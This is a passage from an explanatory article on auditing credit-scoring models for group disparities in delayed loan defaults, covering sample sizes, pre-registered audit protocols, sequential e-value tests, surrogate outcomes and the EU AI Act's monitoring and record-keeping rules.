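Both estimates are optimistic. If default means falling 90 days behind, no loan can default before about month four, so the larger lender would need closer to ten months. Early repayment also removes loans from observation. If borrowers repaid 15% of the open loans early each year, the smaller lender would need about nine and a half years to reach 985 defaults. With five-year loans, it would never reach that number, and the test's power would peak at about 66%.

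A large portfolio can therefore replace a long wait if the gap between groups is constant, but not if it starts late. Suppose the two groups default at the same rate for a year and the hazard ratio then rises to 1.25. Even with a million loans, a test at six months would flag a disparity only by false alarm, at the usual 5% rate.

A larger sample still helps once the gap has begun. With 100,000 loans, the ordinary log-rank test would reach 80% power shortly before month 24. An auditor who had decided in advance to test only defaults after month 12 would reach the same power by about month 18, because the first year's defaults would not dilute the difference.

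A large lender should therefore start with a short audit that uses event dates, and extend it if it has a specific reason to expect a later harm, such as an interest rate that rises after the first year. A small lender may have to wait longer to detect even a gap that stays constant over time, or combine its records with those of other lenders that use the same score.

### A protocol for the audit

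An auditor who chooses the outcome, the groups or the end date after seeing the results can often find a disparity, or avoid finding one. Writing these choices down before the analysis guards against this. The table applies this to the lender.

| Choice to fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Cohort | Everyone who applied between January and June 2027, including those the lender refused |
| Model version | The version that produced the score on the day of the application |
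| Start of follow-up | The day the lender paid out the loan |
| Event | First time 90 days behind on this loan |
| Competing events | Early repayment, refinancing, sale of the loan, death |
| Score strata | Bands of 20 points, with comparisons only inside a band |
| Smallest gap that matters | Hazard ratio of 1.25 |
| Dates of analysis | 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months |
| Rule for repeated looks | A stricter significance threshold at each date |

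Refused applicants have no loan to follow, but keeping them in the cohort lets the auditor compare approval rates and check credit bureau records for their other debts. Leaving these applicants out would repeat the selective labels problem.

When score bands are narrow, like the deciles in the Broward check, the auditor can combine them in one test instead of testing each separately. The auditor subtracts expected from observed defaults within each band and adds up the differences, so a band with only a few defaults still contributes.

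The smaller the gap an audit must detect, the more defaults it needs. Detecting a ratio of 1.10 instead of 1.25 would take about 5,400 defaults. The lender with 100,000 loans would wait about two years and eight months for that many, and the smaller lender would not reach that number within the life of most loans. Choosing the smallest gap that matters requires a judgement about harm, so the lender, regulators and borrowers' representatives should choose it before anyone knows which choice would favour them.

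At each date, the auditor should report the cumulative incidence of default and of early repayment for each group, the number of loans still under observation, and the hazard ratio with its confidence interval. The interval matters most when the result is not significant. If the smaller lender's auditor observes a ratio of 1.25 after one year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.89 to 1.76, so the lender can't present the result as evidence of no disparity. After five years, the same ratio would have an interval from about 1.07 to 1.46.

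If the lender replaces the model during follow-up, the auditor should keep tracking the original borrowers as the old version's cohort and start a new cohort for the new version. Mixing the two cohorts could make fairness drift look like a delayed harm.

Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) describe a similar plan for clinical trials in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*. They also recommend simulating the whole procedure beforehand, with and without a real effect, and documenting what information was available at each look. For a lender, the simulation would show early on that a planned one-year audit has little chance of finding anything.

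### Testing after every default

Annual analyses suit a fixed schedule, but a lender with a live dashboard will check the data far more often. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials with two treatment groups and 20 looks at the data. When the treatments were equally good, two rules that didn't correct for repeated looks raised false alarms in 13% to 15% of trials. One rule used ordinary p-values. The other was Bayesian and stopped the trial once the probability that the new treatment was better passed 97.5%.

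They then compared three rules that did control false alarms.

| Rule | Power with 20 planned looks |
|---|---|
| Group sequential test | 86% |
| E-value test | 72% |
| Bayesian rule with a stricter threshold | 69% |

A group sequential test, like Pocock's, uses a stricter significance threshold at each planned look than a single test would. It was the most powerful test in this simulation, but its guarantee against excess false positives covers only the planned schedule. Ter Schure and colleagues point out that researchers who reach the planned end with a promising but non-significant result can't extend the trial without losing that guarantee. An e-value test allows any number of looks and has no fixed end. Sokolova and Sokolov found that it outperformed the group sequential test under continuous monitoring.

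The log-rank version by ter Schure and colleagues works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the groups have equal default rates. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it at each default by multiplying it by

(chance that this default falls in this group if the hazard ratio is 1.25) / (chance if the rates are equal)

Suppose minority borrowers hold 20% of the open loans. If both groups default at the same rate, there is a 20% chance that the next default is a minority borrower's. If the hazard ratio is 1.25, the chance is 0.2 × 1.25 / (0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8), or 23.8%. A minority default therefore multiplies the score by 23.8/20, or 1.19, and a majority default multiplies it by 76.2/80, or 0.95.

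If the rates are equal, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.19 + 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 1, so the score is not expected to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. The auditor can therefore check the score after every default and report a disparity as soon as it reaches 20.

If minority borrowers account for 24 of every 100 defaults, the score is about 1.6 after 100 defaults and 11 after 500, and it passes 20 after about 630. If they account for 20 of every 100, the score falls to 0.66 after 100 defaults and 0.12 after 500.

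This version tests only for higher default rates in the minority group. To test in both directions, the auditor can keep a second score based on a ratio of 0.80 and require either score to reach 40. When the true ratio is 1.25, the test then needs about 850 defaults on average, fewer than the 985 for a single planned test, because the auditor can stop early when the evidence builds up quickly. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the auditor should plan for up to about 1,200 defaults, which would take the smaller lender about six years. In simulations by ter Schure and colleagues, their method also requires a larger planned sample, but its average sample size is competitive.

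An auditor who assumes too large a hazard ratio can miss a real disparity. If the auditor assumes a ratio of 2 and the true ratio is 1.25, each minority default multiplies the score by 1.67 and each majority default multiplies it by 0.83. The score then shrinks on average, and the auditor will probably never find the disparity. Sokolova and Sokolov warn of this loss of power and advise testing the choice of ratio by simulation.

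E-values also partly solve the problem of replaced models. Ter Schure and colleagues show that researchers can multiply the e-values from separate trials, even if the results of one trial influenced the decision to run the next. Suppose a lender uses three versions of a score in succession, and the e-values for a gap in the same direction are 4, 3 and 2. None is convincing alone, but their product is 24. The auditor can conclude that at least one version had a disparity, but not which one.

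Continuous monitoring can also help an auditor decide when to stop. Sokolova and Sokolov describe confidence intervals that remain valid each time the auditor checks the data. If such an interval lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25, the auditor can report that any average gap so far is smaller than the one that matters. A disparity could still emerge after the auditor stops.

Several sequential methods for fairness audits do not follow people over time. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor queries a model on a fixed pool of test cases, one at a time, and tries to reach a verdict with as few queries as possible. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes tests that monitor new data as they arrive and allow for changes in the model or the population. Both approaches can detect unfairness sooner, but if the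 outcome is a default in year three, they still have to wait until then for the relevant data.

### Estimates before the outcomes arrive

An auditor can often avoid some of the wait by applying the current score to old cases, as the consultants who reviewed PATTERN did. A lender could score applicants from 2021 with its 2026 model and compare defaults over the five years after they applied. This works only if the lender kept the inputs the model needs and didn't train the model on those applicants. It can't detect harm caused by using the new score.

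Another option is to use a surrogate, an early event that stands in for the final outcome. For a loan, it might be falling 30 days behind on payments within three months. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues developed the surrogate index, which combines several early outcomes into a single prediction of the long-term one. An analyst estimates from older records how the early outcomes predict the final one, then applies that relationship to recent cases.

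The method was designed to measure the effects of a treatment. It assumes that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early outcomes, and that the relationship between early and final outcomes is the same in the old and new data. Comparing groups also requires that borrowers with the same early record later default at the same rate, whatever their group.

That condition is calibration by group. A surrogate index is a risk score, so an auditor who uses it to compare groups assumes it has the same property the audit is supposed to test in the lender's score. The invented example below shows two ways this assumption can fail. In the example, the auditor has learned from group A's older loans that 40% of borrowers who fall behind early default later, compared with 5% of the others.

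| | Group A | Group B, if its members lose jobs more often in year two | Group B, if its members have irregular pay but catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind within three months | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Later default among those behind early | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Later default among the others | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Default rate predicted from the surrogate | 8.5% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| Actual default rate | 8.5% | 13.0% | 8.5% |

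With more job losses, the surrogate misses a gap of 4.5 percentage points, and with irregular pay, it shows a gap of about two points that does not exist. The disparity from job losses also starts late, in year two, so an outcome from the first three months can reveal it only if that outcome predicts the job losses.

The auditor can check for these failures in older loans with known outcomes by estimating the relationship separately for each group. If the relationship differs between groups, group-specific estimates can correct the prediction, as long as it hasn't changed since. A surrogate is therefore most reliable when someone has already completed a long audit of a similar population.

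Auditors can also use the model's predictions in place of missing outcomes. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count each pending case according to its predicted probabilities until the real outcome arrives. They find that the estimate's error depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are. In tests on real data, this method sometimes recovered a model's true positive rate but only partly corrected other measures, such as the share of its alarms that were correct.

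This approach understates a within-score disparity because it assumes the score's predictions are right for loans whose outcomes are still unknown. Suppose the lender's score predicts a 10% default rate for a set of borrowers in each group, but the true rates are 10% and 13%. Before any outcomes arrive, the interim estimate is 10% for both groups. When the auditor knows the outcomes of a random half of the loans, the estimated gap is 1.5 percentage points. It reaches the true three points only when all the outcomes are known.

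Proxy monitoring means checking for signs that a model no longer works as it did. Solozobov's April 2026 paper lists seven types of sign, including changes in scores, changes in applicants' characteristics and disagreement between models. It tests three of them on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes added to the data and outcomes withheld for 30 to 180 days.

The combined monitor detected every case in which the characteristics of the transactions changed, but none in which only their relationship to fraud changed. No method that examines only the inputs could detect the second kind of change, because the inputs stay the same.

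The experiment did not compare demographic groups, but the same limit applies to them. If minority borrowers start to default more often while their applications and scores look the same as before, the monitor will not raise an alert. It will also miss a disparity that already existed when the lender installed the model, because it detects only changes. Auditors can use proxy monitoring to decide when to bring an analysis forward, but a lack of alerts is not evidence that groups with the same score have the same outcomes.

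### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some monitoring after deployment. Its strictest rules for deployed systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include AI for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

As currently worded, the monitoring duty in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider, usually the company that develops the system, to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include rules on detecting bias in the data used to develop it.

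Article 72 does not set a length of follow-up, nor does it require providers to record when outcomes happen or to compare people with the same score. A provider could monitor overall accuracy every month and never examine defaults by ethnic group. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use it to recommend recording event dates and suitable follow-up periods. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, does not require providers to use the template.

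The start date is complicated because that amendment postponed only part of the Act.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| General start date, which covers Article 72 | 2 August 2026 |
| Main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit and hiring tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Main rules for high-risk AI under product safety law, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

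The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 72, which sets the monitoring duty. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems under product safety law. It postponed, however, the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements providers must check them against. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect are also exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. A private lender could therefore keep using a credit score from 2026 for years without the monitoring duty applying.

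Providers also depend on lenders and employers for outcome data. Article 72 covers data that users "may" provide. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. A provider that wants default dates should therefore ask for them in those instructions. Financial institutions can meet this monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

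The EU's record-keeping rules are weak for a long audit. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically over their lifetime, and the logs must support monitoring under Article 72. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*.

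Six months is shorter than the nine months the Broward disparity took to become detectable, and about a tenth of the time the smaller lender would need. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs for a five-year loan to be kept for at least five years, though one could argue that this is the appropriate period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Even complete logs would cover the system's activity but might not show whether the borrower later defaulted, so the auditor would still have to link them to repayment records.

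Comparing groups also requires data on ethnicity, health or other characteristics that European privacy law protects. The July 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which allows providers and users of AI systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require them to check for it. For systems outside the high-risk class, and for organisations that use high-risk systems, the article mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, such as when a refusal affects an applicant's next credit score.

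The conditions are strict. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and record why it needed the data. It may not send the data to other parties or give them access to it, which could prevent a lender from sharing borrowers' ethnicity with a credit bureau or an outside auditor. The credit bureau could instead send default dates to the lender, which could do the analysis itself and publish only group totals.

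The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A lender that finds a disparity in year one and changes its model may have to delete the ethnicity data before it can learn whether defaults over the next five years are more equal. To check, it would need to justify collecting the data again for borrowers scored by the new model.
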